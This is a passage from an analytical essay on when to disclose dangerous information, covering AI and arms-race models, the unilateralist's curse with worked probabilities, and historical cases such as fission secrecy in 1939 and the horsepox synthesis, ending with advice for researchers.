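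Their own figures make this doubtful. The Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, when they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so at least 96 per cent of the 1965 force came after the correction. Earlier orders may explain some of it, but a mistaken belief cannot be the main reason for a build-up that continued for four years after the belief was corrected. The model is about safety, but the example gives only numbers of missiles and does not show that American engineers took fewer precautions. States in the model also cannot lie about their capabilities, whereas Khrushchev was bluffing.

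Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of a dangerous public display. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he moved it up after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and the first success came in January 1958. The timing is good evidence that a public success can make a rival hurry, but weaker evidence for the model's explanation, in which both sides speed up because they learn they are close. Sputnik showed Americans that they were behind, and only their own launch four months later showed how close they had been. A failed satellite launch also destroys a rocket without causing a disaster for both countries, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less risky than most.

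The two examples are also hard to separate. Khrushchev made his boast in the same month that Sputnik launched, and the rocket that carried it was a modified missile. The launch revealed a real Soviet achievement and made his false claim about Soviet factories more believable. A holder who reveals one capability should expect rivals to infer others from it, including some that do not exist.

South Africa's secret nuclear programme, another of their examples, produced six weapons and did not set off an arms race. The secrecy may have helped prevent one, but South Africa's neighbours could hardly have joined a nuclear race even if they had known about the programme.

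### What laggards do

In the calculations above, a laggard that knows it is far behind lets the leader proceed safely. This is the main argument for letting a leader reveal a large lead. But a laggard may also be able to use its technology early, before anyone understands it well. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), analyses a race over many periods in which both sides learn as they go. In each period, each side chooses whether to build what it can now or wait until it can build more safely.

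If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even if it gambles, the shared risk is lower while the laggard stays behind. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting across the track. News of a leader's breakthrough would be most dangerous if it reached such a rival, and harmless if it reached one that had already given up.

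*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development according to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Its main question was registered in advance. As its title states, falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe development. This supports the concern that frustrated laggards will act unsafely more than it supports the hope that they will give up. However, the risk in the main question fell on the player alone, rather than being a disaster shared with the rival, and people playing a game are an imperfect guide to how governments or companies behave.

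Stafford and colleagues also warn that sharing safety research can increase total risk. If a finding makes a dangerous technology somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may decide to use the technology now. Total risk increases in this way only while the technology is still quite unsafe, and the increase is less likely when enmity is high. Someone who publishes a partial remedy should therefore consider who was holding back only because no remedy existed.

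All these models treat the amount of information as fixed, but competition can change it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If so, developers would share least when the race is most intense, whether or not openness would make the race safer. The models also compare a world in which everyone's capability is public with one in which nobody's is. A single company can usually decide only whether to reveal its own capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

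### When everyone knows that everyone has heard

A public announcement differs from a private letter with the same contents because each reader knows the others have read it too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show how this can make people worse off even when they reason correctly. Suppose many building managers are deciding how much to spend on replacing the lock. Each wants their spending to match the true danger and to be close to what other managers spend. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight on matching the others. Each has a private estimate of the danger, and all see the same public estimate.

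The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. If the public estimate has precision α and the private ones have precision β, each manager gives the public estimate a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the estimates are equally precise and the managers have no wish to match one another, they give the public estimate a weight of 50 per cent. With r at 0.75, the weight rises to 80 per cent. The managers rely more on the public estimate because it helps them predict one another, and its error then affects all of them in the same direction.

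Morris and Shin measure the loss to society as the average squared distance between people's actions and the correct action. They leave out the benefit of matching others because, in their model, one person's gain from it is another's loss. Suppose the precision of private information, β, is 16 and the weight people place on matching others, r, is 0.75. With no public estimate, the loss is 0.0625. A crude public estimate with a precision of 1 raises the loss to 0.08, and the precision must reach 8 before the loss falls back to 0.0625.

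Those figures are unusual. Making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

and r is above 0.5. The right-hand side is never less than 8, which it reaches at r = 0.75. People's private estimates must therefore be at least eight times as precise as the public one, which means that their typical error is about a third as large. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply that borrows the original title, concluded that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. If public and private estimates are equally precise, the public one always leaves people better off than silence would. In a further reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong welcomed the objection for opening a debate about how much the effect matters in practice.

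Central banks both make announcements and act on the economy directly. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that allowing for direct action considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case. For most holders of dangerous information, Svensson's objection seems more relevant, because outsiders rarely have private knowledge of a rival's progress that is eight times as precise as a careful public report. A government with good spies may be an exception when it hears a rival's boast.

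The finding that people give extra weight to public signals holds more generally than the finding that those signals do harm. Using a broader class of models, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) find in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* that people respond more strongly to public information when each wants to do more of something because others are doing it. Teams in a race cut back on safety partly because they expect their rivals to. A newspaper story that a competitor has dropped its safety tests may therefore have more effect than the same news passed privately to each team, since every team will expect the others to react to the story.

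### Publicity about broken rules

Exposing a competitor that breaks a safety rule can shame the offender and reassure everyone else that somebody is watching, but it can also weaken the rule. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, identify two ways this can happen. People who learn that violations are common may conclude that they would lose little respect by breaking the rule. And if the violation threatens them, they may break the rule in self-defence, as a country might arm itself on learning that its neighbour is building nuclear weapons.

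One model has a state that violates a rule, an enforcer that has found out, and a third state that doesn't know about it. The enforcer should publicize the violation unless exposure would fail to stop the violator and would also provoke the third state into breaking the rule.

An example with invented numbers shows when hiding a violation works. Suppose keeping to the rule is worth 5 to the third state. Breaking it is worth 2, plus 6 for self-defence if the other state has also broken it. If the third state believes this has happened with probability p, it breaks the rule when 2 + 6p is more than 5, that is, when p is above one half. Silence keeps p below one half only if the third state still trusts the other state. Silence reassures it less if it knows that the enforcer sometimes conceals violations. Carnegie and Carson recognise that habitual concealment can erode the rule it is supposed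 to protect.

They tested the model on declassified American documents about secret nuclear weapons programmes after 1967. American leaders tended to hide what they knew when they thought a programme was irreversible and other countries would respond with programmes of their own. Otherwise they shared it to organise pressure. This is good evidence that officials worried about imitation, but not that they were right to, because the documents record predictions about disclosures that never took place. An enforcer can also stay silent for other reasons, such as protecting an ally or an intelligence source, and records of officials discussing imitation may not show which reason was decisive.

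Suppose five lock companies have agreed to test every new lock for a year, and one is secretly selling its locks after six months. If a regulator can force the company to stop, whoever finds out should make it public. If nobody can, disclosure may mainly convince the other four that the agreement no longer binds anyone. But customers also need to know that the lock wasn't fully tested. Carnegie and Carson's model leaves out the harm that secrecy does to customers, because its enforcer cares only about how many states comply.

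### Trading discoveries for restraint

Disclosure can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the pact resembles the treaty under which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

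In the earlier race, a simple promise by the laggard to drop out would not be enough. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, racing gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. If the laggard drops out and the leader takes every precaution, the payoffs rise to 1 and 0.1. But taking every precaution slows the leader, so the laggard could break its promise and win with a safety level just under 0.55. Its expected payoff would then be more than five times what it would get by keeping its word.

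*The IAEA Solution* treats the exchange as ongoing. A laggard that resumes the dangerous work risks losing later discoveries, and a leader that stops sharing faces a renewed race. The pact can therefore work even when the leader could not credibly promise continued cash payments to the laggard. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards of being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a leader far ahead has no reason to share because it has little to fear, while a laggard that is nearly level would have to give up too good a chance of winning. What the leader shares must also be valuable enough to keep the laggard in the pact without helping it with the work it has given up. That may be hard to arrange for a technology such as AI, where one advance often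 serves many purposes.

### Before revealing a capability or a rival's progress

A holder can rarely estimate enmity or decisiveness to one decimal place, but it can ask questions whose answers point one way or the other:

- What do rivals believe now? If they greatly overestimate the holder's progress, the truth may calm them. If they have not thought about the subject, an announcement may start a race.
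- Would the news show a near tie or a wide gap? A near tie is most dangerous when a small lead would settle the race. A wide gap is reassuring unless the laggard is hostile and still has a risky way to win.
- Could rivals check the claim? They may treat a true statement that they cannot verify as a bluff, or read more into it than it says.
- Does everyone have to hear it at once? A private message to one rival gives the others less reason to react to one another.
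- If the news is about somebody else's violation, can anyone make the violator stop, and who would copy it if not?
- Can the holder release what rivals need for safety without revealing how far it has got?

The question about safety would have mattered most to the company with the six-month lock. If it had told its competitor which fire tests its own early designs had failed but kept its launch date secret, the competitor would have had a reason to test more carefully and no deadline to beat.

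## Deciding when several people hold the same secret

In the lock calculations so far, one group decides whether to publish the flaw. Suppose instead that five groups have each found it. All want what is best for the public, none can stop the others, and each has to judge whether publishing would do more good than harm. If four decide against it and the fifth publishes, burglars learn as much as if all five had.

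Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several holders can act alone, the most optimistic holder decides, so harmful acts happen too often. This can be true even when nobody is selfish and the holders' estimates are right on average. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and pay too much.

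Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. Either way, its decision to publish was enough to end the secrecy that all four governments had chosen.

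### The arithmetic of the curse

Let V be the true value of publishing, negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each holder's estimate is V plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so one unit of value is the size of a typical error. In the earlier comparison, publishing the lock flaw at once led to about four more attacks than telling the maker privately. If holders typically misjudge that difference by about four attacks, V is about −1.

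A holder who publishes whenever the estimate is above zero will then publish wrongly if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of 16 per cent. If N holders' errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula Grimes used for leaks. That chance is 58 per cent for five holders and 97 per cent for twenty.

The holders can offset this by requiring a higher estimate before they publish. For twenty holders to be as safe as one, each must wrongly publish less than 1 per cent of the time, so each should publish only if its estimate exceeds about 1.4. For five holders, the threshold is about 0.8.

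This caution rarely keeps a useful finding from being published if there are twenty holders. If publishing is worth +1, there is a more than 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of them will estimate its value at above 1.4. But a holder who uses that threshold and is in fact alone would release the same finding only 35 per cent of the time, instead of 84. Overestimating the number of fellow holders can therefore do harm, as can underestimating it.

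Bostrom and colleagues calculate a different threshold, the one that gives the best average result when V varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. The same method gives about 1.8 for twenty, which is stricter than 1.4 because, among so many holders, someone will almost certainly disclose a very valuable finding even if each of them is hard to convince.

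### When holders make the same mistakes

Holders who have read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories will not make independent errors. Suppose that part of each holder's error is common to all of them and the rest is its own. With V still at −1, the chance that at least one publishes is:

| Share of the error variance that holders have in common | One holder | Five holders | Twenty holders |
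|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| Half | 16% | 41% | 65% |
| Four-fifths | 16% | 30% | 43% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because they bring the most optimistic holder's estimate closer to the others, but they also make agreement less informative. The average of twenty independent estimates would be wrongly positive only about four times in a million, compared with 8 per cent of the time if half the variance is shared. If twenty holders all rely on the same adviser, deferring to them amounts to deferring to that adviser.

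### When one holder can say no

The problem is reversed when everyone has to agree, because any one person can then block the action. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can similarly veto resolutions.

Responding to the curse by giving everyone a veto only replaces a bias towards disclosure with a bias towards withholding. Suppose the five groups agree to publish a warning about the lock only if all of them approve, and that the warning is worth +1. Each group has an 84 per cent chance of approving, so all five approve 42 per cent of the time and the useful warning is blocked 58 per cent of the time. That is exactly as often as five independent holders would release a harmful one. Twenty groups would block the useful warning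 97 per cent of the time.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. A well-meaning person who holds the secret and could publish or block something alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe several ways to do this.

The holders can pool their evidence and reasoning. If five holders with independent errors act on the average of their estimates, they release a finding worth −1 only about 1 per cent of the time. But they may not know of one another, and discussing the finding may spread the information they are worried about. People also often disagree even after hearing the same facts.

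A holder who cannot talk to the others should decide as if they have all chosen to stay silent, because if any of them publishes, her own decision changes nothing. Suppose the value of publishing findings of this kind varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and she estimates the value of hers at +1. If she were the only holder, she should expect a true value of +0.5, because half of an estimate that high is typically error. If she assumes that four others each arrived at a negative estimate, the expected value falls to about −0.5, and she should stay silent. Careful bidders at an auction reason the same way when they bid less than they think an object is worth. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation in practice, because real values rarely come as single numbers.

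Under the last approach, summed up by the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", holders keep their own opinions but give up the decision. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest holder may decide, the risk with five holders falls back to 16 per cent, the same as with one. More plausibly, holders could follow a law or custom that already prevents people from acting alone, or take a majority vote. If they cannot hold a vote, each could publish only if she thinks a majority would favour it.

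With five holders and independent errors, the methods compare as follows:

| How the five decide | Chance of releasing a finding worth −1 | Chance of releasing a finding worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| Each acts only if its estimate exceeds 0.8 | 16% | 99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |
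| All must agree | under 1% | 42% |

Voting does nearly as well as averaging and is much easier to organise. Something like it worked in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines.

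It is less clear who should vote. If only people able to publish the secret can vote, those who thought the work too dangerous to begin are excluded, which favours release. Outsiders who would suffer the harm have a strong claim to a vote, but they cannot judge a secret without learning it. The 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) suggests that holders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. When several countries have the same ability, national laws alone cannot solve the problem, because the most permissive country decides for all of them.

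### Mavericks and whistleblowers

The best-known objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and they admit in their draft that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. A longer case against the principle, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, published on *LessWrong*, adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis as examples of people who rightly acted alone. It argues that punishment, lost funding and loyalty already discourage dissent, that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that people who want restraint should therefore argue from specific harms. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people's instinct to conform may already correct for the curse, in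 which case a conscious rule would make them conform too much.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the rest. They also say that the curse could once have been useful because it offset too much deference to authority, but that this deference has since weakened, at least in science, where prizes reward originality. Neither side has measured how much scientists conform, so Freitas-Groff's objection could still be right.

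The historical examples are weaker evidence about dangerous information. If Galileo had been wrong about the planets, other astronomers could have corrected him with little harm done, but nobody can withdraw a weapon design once it is public. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* accepts that weapons technology needs particular caution, though it considers altruists who act alone a minor factor there.

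Whistleblowers are a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the American war in Vietnam was going. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. This reconciles the principle with Ellsberg's leak but makes the principle less useful, because holders can often get the result they want by choosing who votes.

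A comment below the *LessWrong* post gives a better answer, which is that everyone in the model is judging the common good, while many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that silence was right. Similarly, if four of the five people who know about the lock flaw work for the maker and fear for its sales, the fifth has little reason to defer to them. The draft's example is a criminal cartel, where society gains if each boss is willing to defect.

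The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when one holder ignores the principle because it wants fame or money. The others' restraint may still be worthwhile. If nineteen of twenty holders use the threshold of 1.4 and one publishes on any positive estimate, the chance of a harmful release is 29 per cent. That is nearly twice the chance if all twenty used the threshold, but far below the 97 per cent if none did. If the twentieth holder is certain to publish, however, the others' restraint only delays publication.

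### The case for telling everyone

Another *LessWrong* post, *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, recommends almost the opposite of conformity. It starts from the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and infers that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. It also assumes that nothing can be very dangerous if everyone knows how it works, so a secret shared by a few people only gives them an advantage over everyone else. The post concludes that a holder who knows, or strongly suspects, that even one other person has the information should broadcast it, after a responsible disclosure process with the local government.

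The first step wrongly assumes that a secret is useless now because it will come out eventually. The software flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and the lock maker needs only one year. The second step is reasonable if public knowledge leads to a repair, but it fails for a weakness that nobody can repair. The rule also removes judgement from the decision. Two holders who followed it would always release a finding worth −1, compared with about 29 per cent of the time if each followed their own estimate.

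The most defensible part of the post is its requirement to warn someone first. A reply to the post keeps this requirement but drops the claim that shared secrets are only about power. It argues that one person cannot tell whether a hazard can be mitigated, and that the authorities who could mitigate it may not share that person's values. Responsible disclosure therefore seems better than telling nobody or everybody. This resembles private notice with a deadline, which did well in the lock example.

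### Fission, 1939 to 1940

Nuclear physicists faced this decision in 1939, when they had just learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct how some of them tried to keep the next results from Nazi Germany.

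Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, led the attempt. When he raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

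On 2 February Szilard told Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, by letter that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot's team concluded that Szilard had probably dropped the idea, and published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Meanwhile, the Columbia group settled its own disagreement by something like a vote. Fermi disliked secrecy but said he would abide by the majority, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. When the French result appeared, he thought no secret remained. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per split, on which a chain reaction depended.

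His friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more practical plan. Laboratories would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that the secret would last.

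Joliot refused, and the agreement collapsed. Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to one letter published in *Physical Review*. Weart found other reasons. Joliot believed in open science and did not expect everyone to keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. His team might also lose credit and funding to anyone who broke it. The French, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away.

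Part of this fits the model well. The holders disagreed about how dangerous the results were, and one team with a less alarming estimate undid the restraint of the others. But Joliot was also worried that somebody else would publish first, which the model leaves out. In the model, a holder with many fellow holders should be more cautious, whereas Joliot saw the prospect of many competitors as a reason to publish. He and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, when only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment. Better communication might therefore have achieved more than a better principle. Weart suggests that the French would have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

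It is harder to say whether publication did more harm than good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study done for the institute, says that Joliot's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. It also concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Physicists achieved fairly complete censorship in 1940, in time to withhold the findings that carbon could help sustain a chain reaction and that a reactor could make plutonium. But Georgy Flerov noticed the silence and warned Stalin.

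### Horsepox, 2018

In January 2018 the University of Alberta virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans, with a colleague, published a paper describing how they had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The drug company Tonix had paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine.

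Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that the rest would rightly leave alone. The worry is plausible because even if each of 100 scientists independently had only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would.

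The same problem can arise among journals. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* accepted it. If publishing it was worth −1 and each of three journals judged it independently, the chance that at least one would accept it is 40 per cent. But the two journals may have rejected the paper for reasons unrelated to security, in which case their rejections are not evidence about how dangerous it was.

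Noyce and Evans (2018) defend their paper in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They say that talented scientists did not need it as a blueprint, because earlier publications contained the knowledge, and that the work still takes advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. They had also informed the World Health Organization, obtained institutional approval and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

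This consultation is a serious but incomplete answer to the charge of acting alone. All four agencies were in one country, while the risk was worldwide. NTI, an American non-profit, complained in *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks* that government oversight was lagging behind the technology. A legal review also establishes whether a project is allowed, not whether most informed people would want it to go ahead.

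Informed people disagreed about that. Imperiale (2018), in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, introduced two opposing commentaries. In one, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz argued that the scientific and commercial justification for the work was weak. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, had judged that such work would remain technically hard even after publication. But *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says that many molecular biologists could carry out the published method. Pooling judgements might therefore have left the experts as divided as before.

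KPBS (2018), an American public broadcaster, reported that the American Centers for Disease Control had a natural sample of horsepox. The Tonix executive behind the project said he would not have wanted the synthesis if he had known. This is the best evidence in either case for asking around before acting. Knowing about the sample might not have stopped the synthesis, though, because Noyce and Evans also valued synthesis for the commercial freedom it gave them. A company that hopes to sell a vaccine has interests besides the common good, so the usual model fits imperfectly here too.

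The record does not show that other laboratories had considered the project and decided against it, which would distinguish the curse from a single team's judgement. It is also unclear whether the judgement was wrong. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* treats the episode as an information hazard whether or not the benefits justified it, because news coverage spelled out the implications to people who would not otherwise have worked them out. But the synthesis paper also led the American government and DNA manufacturers to consider stricter checks on orders. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody reacted when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox. If outrage over the first synthesis had restrained other laboratories, the muted reaction to the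 second gave them less reason to expect it again.

### Recognising the curse

A holder should suspect the curse when a finding seems easy to make and useful to publish, yet nobody has published it. Others may have missed it, but some may have found it and decided to keep quiet. Their silence is evidence against publishing if they knew roughly what the holder knows and had nothing to gain from secrecy. It is much weaker evidence if they all got their view from the same source.

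A holder should also consider whether anybody could correct a mistake. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often make individual caution unnecessary. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though competitors may have rejected it, because years of trials will follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Publishing a dangerous method may involve all three, and no later trial can reverse it. A holder who says nothing this month can still publish next month, although the delay itself may do harm.

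The group that found the lock's flaw can trust its own estimate less when more people could publish before the maker finishes the repair. At the invented rate of 0.4 discoveries a year, other groups are unlikely to find the flaw in that time, so the group can largely trust its estimate. But if it tells ten people in confidence and they all feel free to decide for themselves, the chance that at least one of the eleven potential publishers wrongly goes public is 85 per cent. The group should therefore agree with these people on who will make the final decision before telling them about the flaw.

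## What a researcher should do, from first suspicion to release

The lock group compared publication, private notice and silence only after it had found the flaw. Researchers have more choices if they think about disclosure earlier, and any group can lose some of those choices without noticing. For example, a group that has described its results at a conference can no longer give anyone private notice.

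### Before the work begins

A hazard is easiest to deal with before anyone has created it, so Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to judge the danger before they start. In 2001 a team in Australia trying to control mouse populations reported that it had altered the mousepox virus and that the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so other scientists worried that someone could make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine. Once the team had made the virus, it could decide only whether to publish. Another group at the same institution later said that the result had been predictable and that the work should never have begun, but surprises tend to look more predictable in hindsight than they were.

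A team cannot foresee every result, but it can imagine two or three plausible and unwelcome ones and ask who could use them. It should compare each one with what a typical misuser already knows, because what seems obvious to an expert may never occur to a misuser. If the lock group had done this before testing the lock, it could have asked the maker how long the last repair took and who handles security reports while it still had no secret to leak.

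If a team can't tell how dangerous a result would be, Lewis and colleagues usually treat the doubt as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They also highly value information that reduces the doubt, so a literature search or a test on a harmless substitute should come before the risky experiment.

The team can then go ahead, look for a safer experiment that answers the same question, or give up the project. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) suggests starting from the importance of the scientific question. If health officials need to know whether a virus found in animals could spread among mammals, that may justify a risky experiment under safe conditions. Giving HIV a new way to spread wouldn't answer any question that matters to medicine. The test is sensible but hard to apply,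 because the people who judge a question's importance are often the ones who want to work on it. Imperiale and Casadevall also concede that nobody can measure the value of research in real time.

### Which rules apply

A biologist with American government funding has to check the rules at this stage, and they are changing. A broad new policy on dangerous biological research took effect in May 2025. In the same week President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. His order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a germ or toxin more harmful, until a new policy is ready. After a breach, an institution can lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. Before starting, researchers should get a written answer from their funder about which rules apply, and they should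 ask again before publishing.

These rules work mainly through federal grants. Such restrictions do not reach other countries or work with other funding, as Imperiale and Casadevall pointed out about an earlier pause. Official definitions also leave a lot to judgement. The American definition they discuss covers research that people can "reasonably anticipate" others could misuse, and they think most scientists, reviewers and editors are not able to make the risk assessment this requires. They compare policies based on lists of dangerous organisms to searching under a lamppost, since the next threat may not be on the list.

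Journals are a weak second check. The American Society for Microbiology's journals have experts to consult and a procedure for reviewing worrying papers, but many other journals have to decide alone. Imperiale and Casadevall had called for a national board to advise journals, but none existed when they wrote. They say that editors have almost always chosen full publication. An author who expects a refusal can also post the paper on a preprint server before peer review.

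Older rules were written for organisms and experiments, so they fit computer files badly. Researchers have proposed sorting biological data into tiers, like laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and controls would apply only to the small part that could do most to give an AI model dangerous abilities. This is still a proposal, so most researchers who hold such data have to set their own conditions.

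### When a result looks dangerous

Ordinary habits spread a result quickly. Computers back up files to shared servers, and researchers put new findings into slides, progress reports and questions to AI assistants. Everyone who knows about a worrying result should therefore stop copying it at once. One full record on a computer without an internet connection and a backup kept by a second person are usually enough. An outline is enough for other documents. For example, a head of department can arrange legal advice after hearing that "we may have found a weakness in a common product", without learning which product or what the weakness is.

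The team should then repeat the test, preferably with a different member running it, because some alarming results are mistakes. If people are already in danger, there is no time to repeat the test, so a group that learns burglars are using the flaw should tell the maker that day.

Destroying every trace is also a mistake. After the mousepox paper appeared, stories circulated about researchers who had got a surprising result, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the next team to try the same experiment had no warning. The Australian government thought publishing the mousepox result was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

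### Whom to ask, and how much to tell them

Other people who could publish the finding may judge it differently, so the team should consult a few people with different expertise before deciding. For the lock, the advisers might be an engineer who has repaired similar products, a detective who knows how burglars learn new methods, and a security manager who would have to install the repair. At least one adviser should have nothing to gain or lose from publication.

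Consultation also spreads the secret. At the earlier reproduction number of 0.8, each person told the details leads on average to five people knowing them, including that person, so telling three advisers leads to about 15. The group should therefore begin by describing only the class of problem. Without knowing which lock is involved, the engineer can say how long such repairs usually take, and the detective can say whether burglars read technical papers. The group should share the details only with an adviser who cannot answer without them.

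Some hazards are general ideas, and even an outline would reveal most of what makes them dangerous. The team then has to begin with broader questions, perhaps asking an immunologist how the body recognises bacteria without mentioning the bacterium it has in mind. The answers will be less useful, and at some point the team will have to trust somebody with the idea itself.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch compares the process to releasing new software to a few users before everyone else. He suggests asking three trusted people first, then gradually asking more. Unlike faulty software, information can't be withdrawn once an adviser knows it, so each round needs a stronger reason than a software trial would.

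Advisers are most useful when the team asks them to find mistakes in its reasoning. If the team asks only whether they are worried, they may agree out of politeness. The team should also decide in advance what answer would change its mind, because otherwise it can keep asking until somebody agrees.

### Choosing what to release, to whom and when

Next, the team has to decide what to release, to whom and when. Lewis and colleagues would choose the release that puts misusers at the greatest disadvantage compared with everyone else. That often means starting with a small audience, because the team can add readers later but cannot remove them.

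The Smyth report, the official American history of the atomic bomb published in August 1945, shows how a choice of content can go wrong. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) recounts that Leo Szilard thought the report showed other countries the road to the bomb, while officials judged that it revealed nothing vital. The historian Michael Gordin later called it crucial to the Soviet project, which received 30,000 translated copies, and argued that it saved the Soviets from having to write their own guidebook. They also had information from spies, so nobody can say how much time the report saved. But reviewers who check a document fact by fact can easily overlook how selecting and ordering the facts helps a reader.

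Boyd also gives an example of a well-chosen audience and date. In 2005 ABC News investigated poor security at nuclear research reactors on 25 American university campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, the reporters told the universities and the government what they had found, which gave both time to improve security. The fixed date also gave the universities a reason to hurry, like the deadline in the lock example.

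The main forms of release combine these choices differently:

| Form of release | Works best when | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Many defenders need the details and can act on them quickly | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | A repair is on its way | The date keeps slipping, or somebody else publishes first |
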